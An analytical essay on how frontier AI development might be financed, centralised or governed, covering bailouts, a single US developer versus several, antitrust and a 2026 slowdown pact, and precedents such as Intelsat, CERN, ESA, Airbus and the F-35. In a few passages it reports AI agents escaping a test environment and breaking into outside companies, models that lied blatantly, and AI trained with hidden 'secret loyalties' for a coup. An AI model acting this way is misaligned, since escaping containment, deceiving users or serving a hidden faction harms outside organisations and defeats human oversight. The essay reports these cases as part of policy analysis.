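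Investors grew more cautious this fall. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on October 29, their largest one-day drop since the company listed. 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) that an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Yet OpenAI was still raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, almost 50% more than in the spring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic was aiming to list at $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion some of its investors had hoped for in August.

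Lenders had been willing to take large risks before the fall. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) traced almost $50 billion in loans for Anthropic's expansion, much of which lenders arranged before the company's revenue surged. About $34.5 billion pays for chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders with this promise accepted interest of 5.75% or less, while those without it wanted 8.5%. Google gave similar support for $15.2 billion in data center loans. These loans are good evidence that money was not the immediate limit on growth in the summer. But they depend on the financial health of Broadcom and Google, and investors have since become less generous with chipmakers and Google's parent.

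The four largest private spenders would have to cut their 2026 budgets by two-thirds before a state project with Apollo's share of GDP could match them. If they only halved those budgets, they would still spend about $365 billion a year, one and a half times as much as such a project. Cuts of two-thirds would also make chips and data centers much cheaper, so a state project that started afterward would get more for its money than in the earlier calculation.

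### How a bailout could bring government in

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in November 2025 that a federal backstop could make it cheaper to borrow money to buy chips. She withdrew the remark within a day, and David Sacks, then the AI czar, wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI.

If only one developer ran out of money, the government would have little reason to change its mind. Microsoft, Amazon or Google could buy the developer, and other companies would rent the data centers. The pressure for a rescue would be much greater if several borrowers failed together. Banks, insurers and private credit funds have lent money for AI data centers, and suppliers that gave guarantees could also take losses. Broadcom, for example, could owe up to $29 billion on the Anthropic chips.

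The government might also lend money to a failed developer for national security reasons. A bankruptcy court would normally seek the best price for the company's assets, including its model weights. The government can block a sale to a foreign buyer, but officials might also worry about researchers leaving for other countries or about poor security during the sale. A loan could keep the company together until they found an American buyer.

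Bailouts have given the US government control of companies before. In 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion, and the government received almost 80% of the company. The Treasury put about $50 billion into General Motors and held 61% of it after its bankruptcy in 2009. Before the bankruptcy, officials forced out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, but they said they did not want to run the company day to day. The Treasury sold its last shares in 2013, losing about $11 billion overall.

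The government could not simply repeat these rescues. The law that funded most of the General Motors bailout no longer allows new investments, and since 2010 the Federal Reserve has been barred from designing an emergency loan program to save a single company. Congress would probably have to pass a new law, as it did in 2008 after first rejecting the bailout. In a crisis, Congress could attach conditions that companies would have rejected a year earlier, such as requiring government approval for large training runs or giving the government a majority of board seats.

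But a rescued developer would be a poor start for a national project. It would own few chips, and its researchers' shares would have lost most of their value. Google and Microsoft could probably still hire those researchers away. To pool the chips as Berg and Ho imagine, the government would also need control over healthy companies that had not asked for help.

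## Choosing between one American developer and several

A government that pooled the leading companies' chips would also have to choose between merging the companies into one developer, as Aschenbrenner expects, and dividing the chips among several. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar analyzed this choice for Forethought in December 2024 and debated it with readers on the forum LessWrong. They define centralization as merging all the Western developers or shutting down all but the leader, so that only one organization does pre-training, the stage in which a model acquires general abilities from huge amounts of data. They treat "Western" as practically the same as American, because most of Google DeepMind's data centers are in the United States.

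They are very uncertain, but their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power.

### Racing between American companies

A developer with a rival close behind has a reason to release its model quickly and cut safety testing short. A merger would remove most of this pressure, though teams inside the merged developer might still race one another.

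But competition can also improve safety. Developers can look for flaws in one another's models, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and build safer products for customers who want them. Regulation could limit the harmful kinds of racing. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect a merger to reduce racing between US developers, but perhaps not by much.

There was evidence of both effects in 2026. By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international system for slowing AI development. The signatories said that competitive pressure kept any one lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But researchers at Amazon, which develops its own models, found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario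 Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) also reports that when Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, Altman said within about a day that OpenAI would do the same. Matching that promise requires a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so it is weak evidence that companies would also compete on caution when the sacrifice is large.

Customers have not put much pressure on developers. In a 2025 comment under the post, a reader admitted switching to newer models because they were more capable, even though they lied blatantly. A co-author agreed that this counted against relying on consumer pressure.

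### Why a faster leader might race less

A merger could speed up American AI development and still make the race with China less intense, because a developer that is further ahead can pause for longer without being overtaken. Suppose the American developers are 12 months ahead of China when their AI becomes dangerous enough to need a long safety review. They can spend up to 12 months on the review without losing their lead. If a merger had put them nine months further ahead, roughly the gain from pooling the five leading developers' chips, they would have 21 months for the review.

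The extra time could easily disappear. If China merged its own developers and also gained nine months, the American lead would be back to 12 months. If Chinese spies copied the weights, almost no lead would remain. The argument also depends on officials knowing how far ahead they are and acting rationally. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically hard to stop, however large its lead.

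A merged developer might not be faster. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that a merger would slow progress a great deal. Another comment compared a merger to fusion research, where advocates of one large type of reactor, the tokamak, won most of the government funding for decades and left little for other designs. A reader replied that fusion had mainly been waiting for better magnets and electronics. If the fusion comparison holds, a single AI developer could make the same mistake by using nearly all its chips on one method. With several companies, at least one might be well managed or choose a better approach.

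Some readers would welcome a slowdown because it would allow more time for safety work. One author replied that a delay aimed at particular dangers is better than bureaucracy that makes everyone slower and less competent. Davidson and Hadshar think the overall effect on the race with China is unclear, but that the race would probably intensify.

### How China might respond to a national project

A reader objected that the reward for stealing a model depends on what it can do, so China should want to steal an equally capable model just as much from a private company as from a merged project. The authors answered that a merger would also send a signal. If Washington put all its resources into one project, Beijing might conclude that AGI would decide the balance of power and that the United States intended to dominate. It could then spend more on its own AI, try harder to steal American weights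 or even blockade Taiwan to cut off chip supplies.

The signal might be different if the United States merged its developers for safety and said so. The paper described this as much less likely than a merger to beat China, given how American politicians already talked about the race.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would try to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. It would probably start with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, and could move on to cyberattacks on power plants and physical strikes on data centers. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and warn that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be easy to notice and would invite such attacks.

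States have sabotaged rival weapons programs before. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up equipment at the Vemork plant in Norway that produced heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. But the Allies were already at war with Germany. A Chinese strike on a data center in Texas could start a war between nuclear powers, so covert sabotage is much more likely than an open attack.

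Keeping the companies separate would only partly protect them from a Chinese attack. If Beijing feared an AI system's capabilities, it could attack a private developer too, and satellite images already show the largest data centers. Several developers would be harder to stop with one attack if they used different sites. An openly announced merger would probably increase the danger, but the size of the effect is a guess because there has been no such merger for China to respond to.

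### Concentration of power and the risk of a coup

Davidson and Hadshar are most worried about who would control a single developer. The outsiders who understand frontier models well enough to expose wrongdoing often work for rival developers, and merging the developers into one would remove those rivals along with their reasons to speak up. The merged developer would also probably work more closely with the White House, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to each of five.

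A single developer's customers would also be in a weaker position. With no competitors to lose business to, the developer could sell weaker models at high prices and keep the best for itself and the government. People outside the project would then lack tools that its leaders could use to gain still more power.

In the worst case, a small group could use the project to take over the country. People who attempt a coup normally need soldiers and officials to cooperate, but advanced AI could do much of that work instead. The group might also train the AI to have "secret loyalties", a hidden tendency to serve the group's interests, which would be harder to find with fewer independent experts. Competition between developers could make such a plot easier in one way, though, because a chief executive in a close race has an excuse for skipping checks.

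A law could require a merged developer to let many companies sell services based on its models and to publish its risk assessments, and could forbid it to lobby or invest in the media. But officials would have to enforce these rules. If the project stopped selling its best model, customers would have no rival to switch to, and the officials responsible for enforcement might benefit from the change. A company with competitors would lose customers to them if it did the same, even if no official acted. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that would reliably stop a single project from ignoring its rules once it was powerful enough.

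Competition would also stop working as a check if one company got far ahead. One proposal to prevent this is to make the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader could also be required to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power, a measure that counts improvements in algorithms as well as the amount of computation.

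Having several developers is only a partial check on government. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon was free to look for another supplier, so the refusal alone could not prevent AI surveillance. Competition did not protect Anthropic or OpenAI from government pressure in June.

Davidson and Hadshar are confident that a merger would concentrate power, but unsure how much, since power might become concentrated even with several developers. One reader pointed out that their conclusion also depends on people staying in control of AI. If the first superintelligence is likely to escape control, the quality of the project that builds it matters more than the number of its competitors. Davidson and Hadshar, who put the risk of catastrophe from AI pursuing the wrong goals below 10%, replied that even someone who thought the risk was much higher should be unsure about a merger,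 because merging might make the race with China worse.

### The number of developers and the risk of theft

A merged developer would have fewer separate networks to protect and could get the government's best security. But it would be a more valuable target, and foreign spies might attack it sooner, before its defenses were ready.

A single project could even have more weak points than several small companies. Some weak points, such as login systems, increase with the number of organizations, but others increase with the number of people and buildings. One author gave the example of three labs with 100 employees each. If the government replaced them with a single project and greatly increased funding, it might have 1,000 employees. Spies would then have more than three times as many people to bribe, blackmail or trick.

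A reader used made-up numbers to argue for a merger. Suppose spies have a 50% chance of stealing the weights of a single project. With three developers, the spies would have to divide their efforts, so their chance against each might fall to 33%. Their chance of succeeding at least once would still be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. For three developers to be as safe as one, the chance against each would have to fall to about 21%.

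This calculation treats the three attacks as independent and the three models as equally valuable. If the same method worked or failed against all three developers, the combined risk would be closer to 33%. Stealing the third-best model would do less damage than stealing the best.

One of the authors replied that the important question was whether security would reach an acceptable level. The author expected that the government could protect two to five developers at SL4 and perhaps SL5, well above what any company had reached in 2024.

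A single project can also have serious security failures. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb's design to the Soviet Union despite the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger would make model weights harder to steal but might not reduce the chance that China succeeds. They think it is more likely to stop criminals and weaker states, which have fewer resources.

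### The best case for a merger

Some readers thought Davidson and Hadshar had left out the best argument for a merger. One of them compared developing AGI to drawing balls from an urn, in which some balls are safe systems and others are catastrophic. If each project had an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, five projects would carry a combined risk of about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). The reader argued that a safe system built a few months before a catastrophic one might not help much, because destroying things is easier than protecting them.

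One argument for having several developers is that one good developer might make all the others safer. It could find a reliable way to control advanced AI, or produce such clear evidence of danger that every company and regulator changed course. Suppose each developer has a 40% chance of success. If two of five succeed, the world has two safe systems and three unsafe ones. If there is only one developer, there is a 60% chance that the world has no safe system. However, companies may be unwilling to share valuable methods with their competitors.

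The choice depends mainly on whether safe AI can contain unsafe AI. One author thought several developers were better for now, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending civilization. In a later exchange, an author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

Events in 2026 give some support to the case for fewer developers. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. More developers meant more opportunities for such failures. But a merger would not have removed the risk, since one large developer can also run many experiments at once.

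A merged developer would be easier to stop, because fewer people would have to agree. It could investigate a worrying test result without giving a domestic rival time to catch up. Separate companies sometimes stop on their own, and Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. But a 2023 open letter asking all labs for a six-month pause did not persuade any of them.

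The merged developer could also combine every company's safety research without disputes over trade secrets. A single regulator could stop several developers at once if they all needed its permission for large training runs. One reader said that a system this strict would amount to centralization. The authors disagreed, because the companies would still have separate owners and models. This arrangement would offer much of the benefit of having only one developer to pause, with less concentration of power, but it would depend on a competent regulator.

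### Sharing only the basic training

Another compromise is to merge only the pre-training. A comment under the post describes a design in which one public or private project would pre-train the models and test them for catastrophic risks. More than five companies would then adapt the models to particular tasks and sell them. The project could not sell services, lobby or try to shape public opinion. Since no other Western developer could do larger pre-training runs, companies would have no reason to race at that stage.

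The companies could still race after pre-training, when developers now improve models a great deal, especially by having them practice tasks and rewarding success. Regulators would have to check this work too, because it can give a model dangerous new abilities.

The project would also be allowed to build AI agents for its own research, so it might have more capable systems than any of the companies it supplied. The design would improve public access to AI, but the project's power would still depend on rules that could change. A later government could, for example, lift the ban on other activities.

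### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter offered a voluntary way to reduce the number of developers shortly before AGI is built. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI seems to have abandoned this promise. The principles it issued in April 2026 leave it out, according to Euronews (2026). The old charter was apparently still on OpenAI's website that month (Willison, 2026), so the company may not have formally withdrawn the promise. Either way, the promise is a poor basis for planning, because the charter did not define a safety-conscious project or say who could decide that one existed. OpenAI has since chosen to cooperate with its rivals while still competing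 with them.

### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they normally treat an agreement to fix prices or limit output as illegal without considering the reasons for it.

Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this stricter category because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that the companies had an agreement. A safety defense might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger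 the public.

Other kinds of cooperation carry less risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint tests, reports of accidents and near misses, shared computing power for safety work, and models that developers build together for safety tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's publicly released models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators.

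| What the developers do | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Share information about cyber threats | A 2015 law provides an antitrust exemption |
| Do joint safety research | Usually the rule of reason; a joint-research law can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount |
| Hire the same auditor, whose test results trigger pauses | Easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one firm's failed test still restricts the others |
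| Sign an agreement to pause | May be illegal whatever the reason; the joint-research law excludes limits on output |
| Obey a law that requires a pause | Little antitrust risk, because the companies are following a legal order |

A private merger of the leading developers would face a separate law, the Clayton Act, which bars mergers that may substantially reduce competition. Federal officials could choose not to sue, but states and private parties still could. A government-owned developer would have more protection, since the Supreme Court held in 2004 that antitrust law did not apply to the US Postal Service, which is part of the federal government. Congress could remove most of the uncertainty by passing a law that authorizes the merger.

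Another option is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president arrange voluntary agreements between competitors to meet a threat to national defense and gives the participants a defense against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. These agreements usually help the government get more of something, so a court might question one that limited AI development.

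### The companies' attempt to slow down together

These legal questions became practical on September 12, 2026, when Amodei called on developers in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He wanted companies to slow down enough to make their models safe, without halting training. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, but neither the US nor the Chinese government had.

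Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs built the case almost entirely on the executives' public statements and did not claim that the safety concerns were fake.

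The executives' statements show that competing developers can agree in public on the need for restraint. They are much weaker evidence that the companies would keep a promise that hurt their business, and they do not prove that the companies made a binding agreement.

Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call their request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration reportedly called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The suspicion is reasonable, since the leading companies could use a joint slowdown to protect their position while smaller rivals struggled to meet the new standards.

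Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and were working on new ones in July 2026, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. A favorable answer would lower the risk of a federal case, but it would not prevent lawsuits by consumers or state attorneys general.

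An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe either. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin points out, and its guidance on joint standards has a safe harbor for sustainability but none for AI safety.

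## Writing allied rules: what Intelsat, CERN, ESA and Airbus did

Companies that want to cooperate on AI must work within existing antitrust law. Allied governments have more freedom because they can create a joint project by treaty and write its rules themselves. They have to decide how to divide the votes, the costs, the work and the resulting knowledge. Western governments have done this in several ways since the 1950s. The closest precedent for a US-led AI consortium is the satellite organization Intelsat.

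### Why the United States shared its satellite system

In May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy committed the United States to a global system of communications satellites. The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 created COMSAT, a private company that would build the system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half of COMSAT's shares and the public owned the rest. The president appointed three of its 15 directors.

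The United States had the money and technology to build the Intelsat satellite system alone, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). COMSAT raised $200 million from investors in June 1964, and it ordered the first satellite before any other country had joined. But the US government wanted a Cold War propaganda victory, which it could hardly win by imposing a system on other countries. It also needed those countries to build ground stations or allow them on their territory. And it wanted to stop AT&T, which was planning its own satellites, from creating a monopoly that would probably have served only rich countries.

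The first governments signed Intelsat's interim agreements on August 20, 1964, just under two years after Congress passed the law. The United States had excluded the United Nations and developing countries from the talks because it expected them to demand one vote per country. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc, which saved time. They also had their own reasons to accept weighted voting, in which a member's votes depend on its investment or use. *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* (Slotten, 2015) notes that weighted voting gave Western Europe more influence than most of the world had, and that Britain looked to the International Monetary Fund as a model.

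The agreements were quick to negotiate largely because they were temporary. The United States got most of the control at first and promised to renegotiate within a few years. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink by then, so the Europeans could hope for better terms.

### Counting the votes of 1964

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave each member a quota, a percentage that determined its share of the system's cost and ownership and its votes on the governing committee. The negotiators set the quotas by estimating how much each country would use the satellites, mostly from its international telephone traffic.

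| Member | Votes | Share of the first $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | $122 million |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | $16.8 million |
| France | 6.1 | $12.2 million |
| West Germany | 6.1 | $12.2 million |
| Other European members | 9.9 | $19.8 million |
| Canada | 3.75 | $7.5 million |
| Australia | 2.75 | $5.5 million |
| Japan | 2.0 | $4 million |

The United States held 61 votes and the other members held 39, so it could win an ordinary vote alone. But the treaty required a supermajority for 14 kinds of major decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts. These needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in total, so no major decision could pass without the United States.

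The United States could not reach 73.5 without Europe either. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 votes, which would bring the US total to 69.5, so at least four more votes had to come from European members.

But they could only delay certain decisions about the first global system, which covered the choice of satellite, the budget, contracts and launches. If the committee had not agreed on one of these after 60 days, the required margin fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5. The United States, Canada, Australia and Japan then had exactly enough votes to go ahead. Washington had insisted on including the other three countries in the talks as a counterweight to Europe.

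New members could join, and everyone else's quota would then shrink in proportion. The treaty limited the newcomers' combined original quotas to 17%, so the US share could fall from 61% to no lower than about 50.6% (61 × 0.83), which guaranteed a majority. Forethought gives the initial US share as 60.1% and the guaranteed minimum as 50.5%, but a 60.1% share could have fallen to 49.9%. The 60.1% is probably a slip.

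New members also weakened Europe. If countries outside Europe joined with a combined 10% of the votes, the United States would have 54.9 votes and could get up to 17.65 more from members outside Europe, well above the 12.5 it needed. Europe would lose its power to block a major decision once such newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes. A fixed margin protects a group of allies only while membership stays roughly the same.

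The committee made most of its decisions unanimously, so it rarely had to use these thresholds. But members knew who would win a vote, which probably affected what they would accept without one.

### COMSAT's two roles

COMSAT cast the American votes on the committee and managed the project. As manager, it proposed the budgets, recommended satellite types and chose the contractors. The other members could set its general policies and had to approve any contract above $500,000. But they relied on COMSAT for most of the information they needed to judge its proposals.

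This arrangement produced results quickly. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit in April 1965, and Intelsat covered the whole world in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The US government also got the type of satellite it wanted. AT&T had been working on satellites in medium orbits, which need expensive ground stations to track them. Intelsat chose satellites that stay above one point on the equator, which poorer countries and the US military could use with simpler equipment.

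Intelsat bought its equipment through competitive contracts. COMSAT had to look for the best equipment at the best price, and it had to spread the work among members, roughly in proportion to their quotas, only if bids were comparable. US companies had a long head start from government research and usually won. By about 1972, the United States had supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital and received 92% of the money Intelsat spent. Competition probably gave members better satellites for their money, but it did little to build up a satellite industry in Europe.

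Any member could use inventions made under Intelsat contracts without paying royalties, though only for the shared system. But the rule excluded rockets, and Europe had none that could launch a communications satellite. From 1965, US policy was to withhold help from satellite systems that might compete with Intelsat. When France and West Germany asked NASA in 1968 to launch their Symphonie satellites, NASA would agree only if the satellites were experimental.

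In July 1973 European governments approved a rocket of their own, Ariane, which later took most of the world's commercial launch market. France already had military and political reasons to want its own rocket, but the uncertainty about American launches helped persuade the others. An AI consortium that shared its models but let Washington cut off allies' chips could give those allies a similar reason to build their own.

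Intelsat members had to pay their share of the first $200 million. They could decline to pay more, but those who paid more would gain a larger quota and therefore more votes. All the members had to meet before total contributions could exceed $300 million. A member that left still had to pay for contracts signed while it belonged. AI costs are growing much faster than satellite costs did, so the same rules could soon leave the smaller members with almost no votes.

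### How the United States lost its majority

Intelsat's interim agreements required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and set a target of replacing the interim rules a year later. The talks took longer than planned, and the new agreement did not take effect until February 1973. The interim rules stayed in force until then, so each delay extended the American majority. Abbott Washburn, a US negotiator interviewed for COMSAT History, recalled that for its first six years Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States".

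Under INTELSAT's 1971 agreement, members still paid according to how much they used the satellites. Each government got one vote in a new assembly, which dealt with general policy and could declare that a member had left if it breached its obligations. But the organization was run by a board of governors whose members had unequal votes.

INTELSAT's agreement capped each governor's share of the board's votes at 40% and divided any excess equally among the other governors. For example, if the United States accounted for 52% of use and the board had 20 governors, the United States would pay for 52% of the system but cast 40% of the votes. Each of the other 19 governors would gain about 0.6 percentage points.

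A major decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however many votes they had. The United States had 40% of the votes, so it could pass a proposal the first way with at least three other governors who held another 26.7%. The other governors had only 60%, so they could not reach two-thirds without the United States. But they could still pass a proposal the second way unless at least three of them joined the United States in opposing it.

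COMSAT also lost its permanent role. It received a six-year management contract, and Intelsat's own staff, under a director general, took over in 1979. The new rules required open international bidding and dropped the preference for spreading comparable contracts among members.

The United States had expected to lose influence. It had already made the early decisions that mattered most to it, such as the type of satellite, so the exchange was reasonable. Allies should be more careful about accepting the same exchange for AI. If the interim period produced a model that gave the United States a much larger lead, Washington would have less reason to honor its promise to share control. An agreement could reduce this risk by setting a date on which the interim voting rules expire, even if the members have not agreed on new ones.

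Intelsat also lost its monopoly over time. A member that wanted a separate international satellite system had to consult Intelsat first, but Intelsat could only make recommendations. Private competitors began to challenge Intelsat and COMSAT in March 1983, according to Cowhey and Aronson's *The Great Satellite Shootout*. President Reagan allowed competition the next year, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

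### CERN: equal votes and open results

Twelve European countries founded CERN in the 1950s, when physicists and governments associated nuclear research with the bomb. Its convention (UK Foreign Office, 1960) therefore bars the laboratory from military work. It also requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them available.

Each member state has one vote on CERN's council and pays according to its national income, averaged over several years. Germany pays about a fifth of the members' contributions but has the same formal vote as Estonia.

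The large contributors still have more influence when CERN needs money. In June 1994, most members were ready to approve the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest accelerator. Germany and the United Kingdom held up the decision because they wanted France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory, to pay more. The two hosts offered extra contributions, and the council approved the project that December.

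CERN does much of its work itself, with its own staff and thousands of visiting researchers. When it buys equipment, it tries to direct contracts to countries that have received too few, without paying more for the equipment. A company from one of these countries can win a contract if its bid is close to the lowest and it agrees to match the lowest price. An AI consortium could use the same rule for buildings or cooling equipment.

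Open publication made it easy for physicists around the world to join CERN's work, and in 1993 CERN let anyone use the World Wide Web software for free. The same openness would defeat the purpose of a secret AI project. A consortium could still publish research on how to test a model or find its flaws, as long as the research did not help others build dangerous models.

### ESA: optional programs and national returns

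The European Space Research Organization, one of the two organizations that became the European Space Agency (ESA), built scientific satellites. According to ESA's history of the period, the research organization's charter did not provide for practical satellites, such as those for communications, so members needed a new convention and new financial arrangements before it could build them. An AI consortium whose charter covered only research could have the same problem if it wanted to sell a product.

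The European Launcher Development Organization tried to build a rocket by dividing it among countries. Britain made the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, while Italy built the test satellite. Each government managed its own contractors, and nobody had full authority over the rocket. The rocket never put a satellite into orbit. The members canceled it in 1973 and chose Ariane instead. France paid more than 60% of Ariane's development cost, and the French space agency managed the work.

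ESA's convention of 1975 combined compulsory and optional programs. All members contribute to the science program and the agency's basic costs in proportion to national income. They can choose whether to join other programs, such as rockets or Earth observation, and how much to pay. Each country has one vote but cannot vote on optional programs it hasn't joined. Most of ESA's money now goes to optional programs, and a country that dislikes one can stay out while other members go ahead.

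ESA also distributes contracts among countries roughly in proportion to their contributions. A country that provides 20% of a program's money should receive about 20% of the value of the program's contracts. ESA measures this by dividing the country's share of contracts by its share of contributions. If the country received 18%, the ratio would be 0.9, and ESA would look for ways to give the country's companies more work.

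Finance ministers like this rule because most of the money they spend comes back to companies at home. It also lets countries build industries that could not win an open competition. But ESA can't always choose the cheapest supplier, and contractors may have to add and manage partners in several countries to meet the national targets. If the best supplier of a part charged €100 million and a company in an underrepresented country charged €115 million, choosing the second would add 15% to the cost of that part.

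The total effect on ESA's costs is hard to measure because no rocket has been built under two different sets of purchasing rules. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended phasing out the system, which it blamed for fragmenting the space industry. ESA has tried a different order in a program to support new rocket companies, first choosing promising companies and then asking their home governments for money.

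Proportional return would suit an AI project's facilities better than the design of its model. Members could build data centers, power plants or testing laboratories in several countries, though each site would need protection. Dividing the design of one model among national teams would be much harder, because its data, software and training methods have to work together. It would also give more people access to the project's secrets.

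### Airbus: from national work shares to one company

Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership between French and German aircraft companies that could not compete alone with Boeing. By 1979 it had four partners. The French and German companies each held 37.9%, British Aerospace held 20% and the Spanish company CASA held 4.2%. Governments lent them much of the money to develop new aircraft and got it back through payments on sales.

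Each Airbus partner specialized. British factories made the wings, German factories made much of the fuselage, Spain made tail sections, and France made the cockpit and assembled most of the aircraft. The partners kept their expertise from one model to the next and made an airliner that sold well worldwide. The fixed work shares also gave governments a reason to keep paying, since canceling an aircraft would eliminate jobs at home.

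But the partners owned Airbus and also supplied its parts, so each could earn more by charging Airbus a high price. Each also kept its true costs from the others, and nobody could easily move work from an expensive factory to a cheaper one. In 2001 the partners combined their Airbus factories and staff into a single company, with one management that could see all the costs. The European aerospace group EADS owned 80% and Britain's BAE Systems 20%.

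The merger did not immediately change working habits that had developed over 30 years. In 2006 Airbus announced long delays to its largest aircraft, the A380, partly because German and French engineers had used different versions of their design software. Wiring made in Hamburg did not fit when workers tried to install it in Toulouse.

An AI consortium could follow the Airbus model by making one member responsible for chips, another for power and a third for training the model. The member that trained the model would gain the most valuable knowledge. The others would have to trust its account of what the model could do, because a frontier model is harder to judge from outside than a finished wing, which Airbus partners could inspect.

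### The F-35: allied tiers under American control

The F-35 fighter program shows how the United States shares secret military technology with allies. The United Kingdom was the only partner in the first tier and contributed about $2 billion to development. Italy and the Netherlands joined the second tier for roughly $1 billion and $800 million. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey joined the third for about $100 million to $175 million each.

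The partners' companies competed for contracts instead of splitting the work in fixed shares, so a partner's share of the work could be much larger or smaller than its share of the payments. British companies make about 15% of each aircraft by value, far more than Britain's share of the planned purchases.

Partners that paid did not get full access to the technology. In 2006 Britain threatened to withdraw unless it could operate and maintain its aircraft independently, and it then reached an understanding with the United States. But in 2009 US officials said that no partner would receive the aircraft's software source code. Britain could fly the plane and make parts of it, but still depended on the United States for important changes.

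The United States also kept the power to exclude a partner. It removed Turkey from the program in 2019 after Turkey bought a Russian air defense system that US officials feared could collect information about the F-35. Removing Turkish companies from the supply chain took longer. They made more than 900 parts, and some continued deliveries until 2022 while the program found replacements.

Belfield gives the F-35's research and development cost as $400 billion, which is too high. In 2013, US government auditors put the cost of developing and buying the American aircraft at $395.7 billion. Development accounted for $55.2 billion of that, and most of the rest was for buying nearly 2,500 aircraft. The development figure is the better comparison for the cost of developing an AI model, because the total also includes buying the aircraft, which is closer to the cost of putting a model into use.

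### How AI differs from satellites

Forethought considers Intelsat a promising model for AI despite several differences, the most serious of which is military use. Governments put their secret communications on separate military satellites, and the 1971 agreement left national security systems outside Intelsat's control. Members could not separate civilian and military AI as easily, because the same frontier model can write business software and help plan a cyberattack. Forethought suggests giving full technical access to only a few close allies and offering the rest a more limited membership.

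AI is also easier to copy than a satellite. A country that obtained a satellite's plans still had to build it and find a rocket to launch it, while a thief with suitable chips can run stolen weights at once. Sharing inventions with every member was therefore much less risky for Intelsat than sharing weights would be for an AI consortium.

Private companies are also in a stronger position now. In 1964 the US government controlled the rockets and could create COMSAT before any private company had built a global satellite network. AI companies already have the models, customers around the world and most of the researchers. A new consortium would have to hire these companies, buy them or compete with them.

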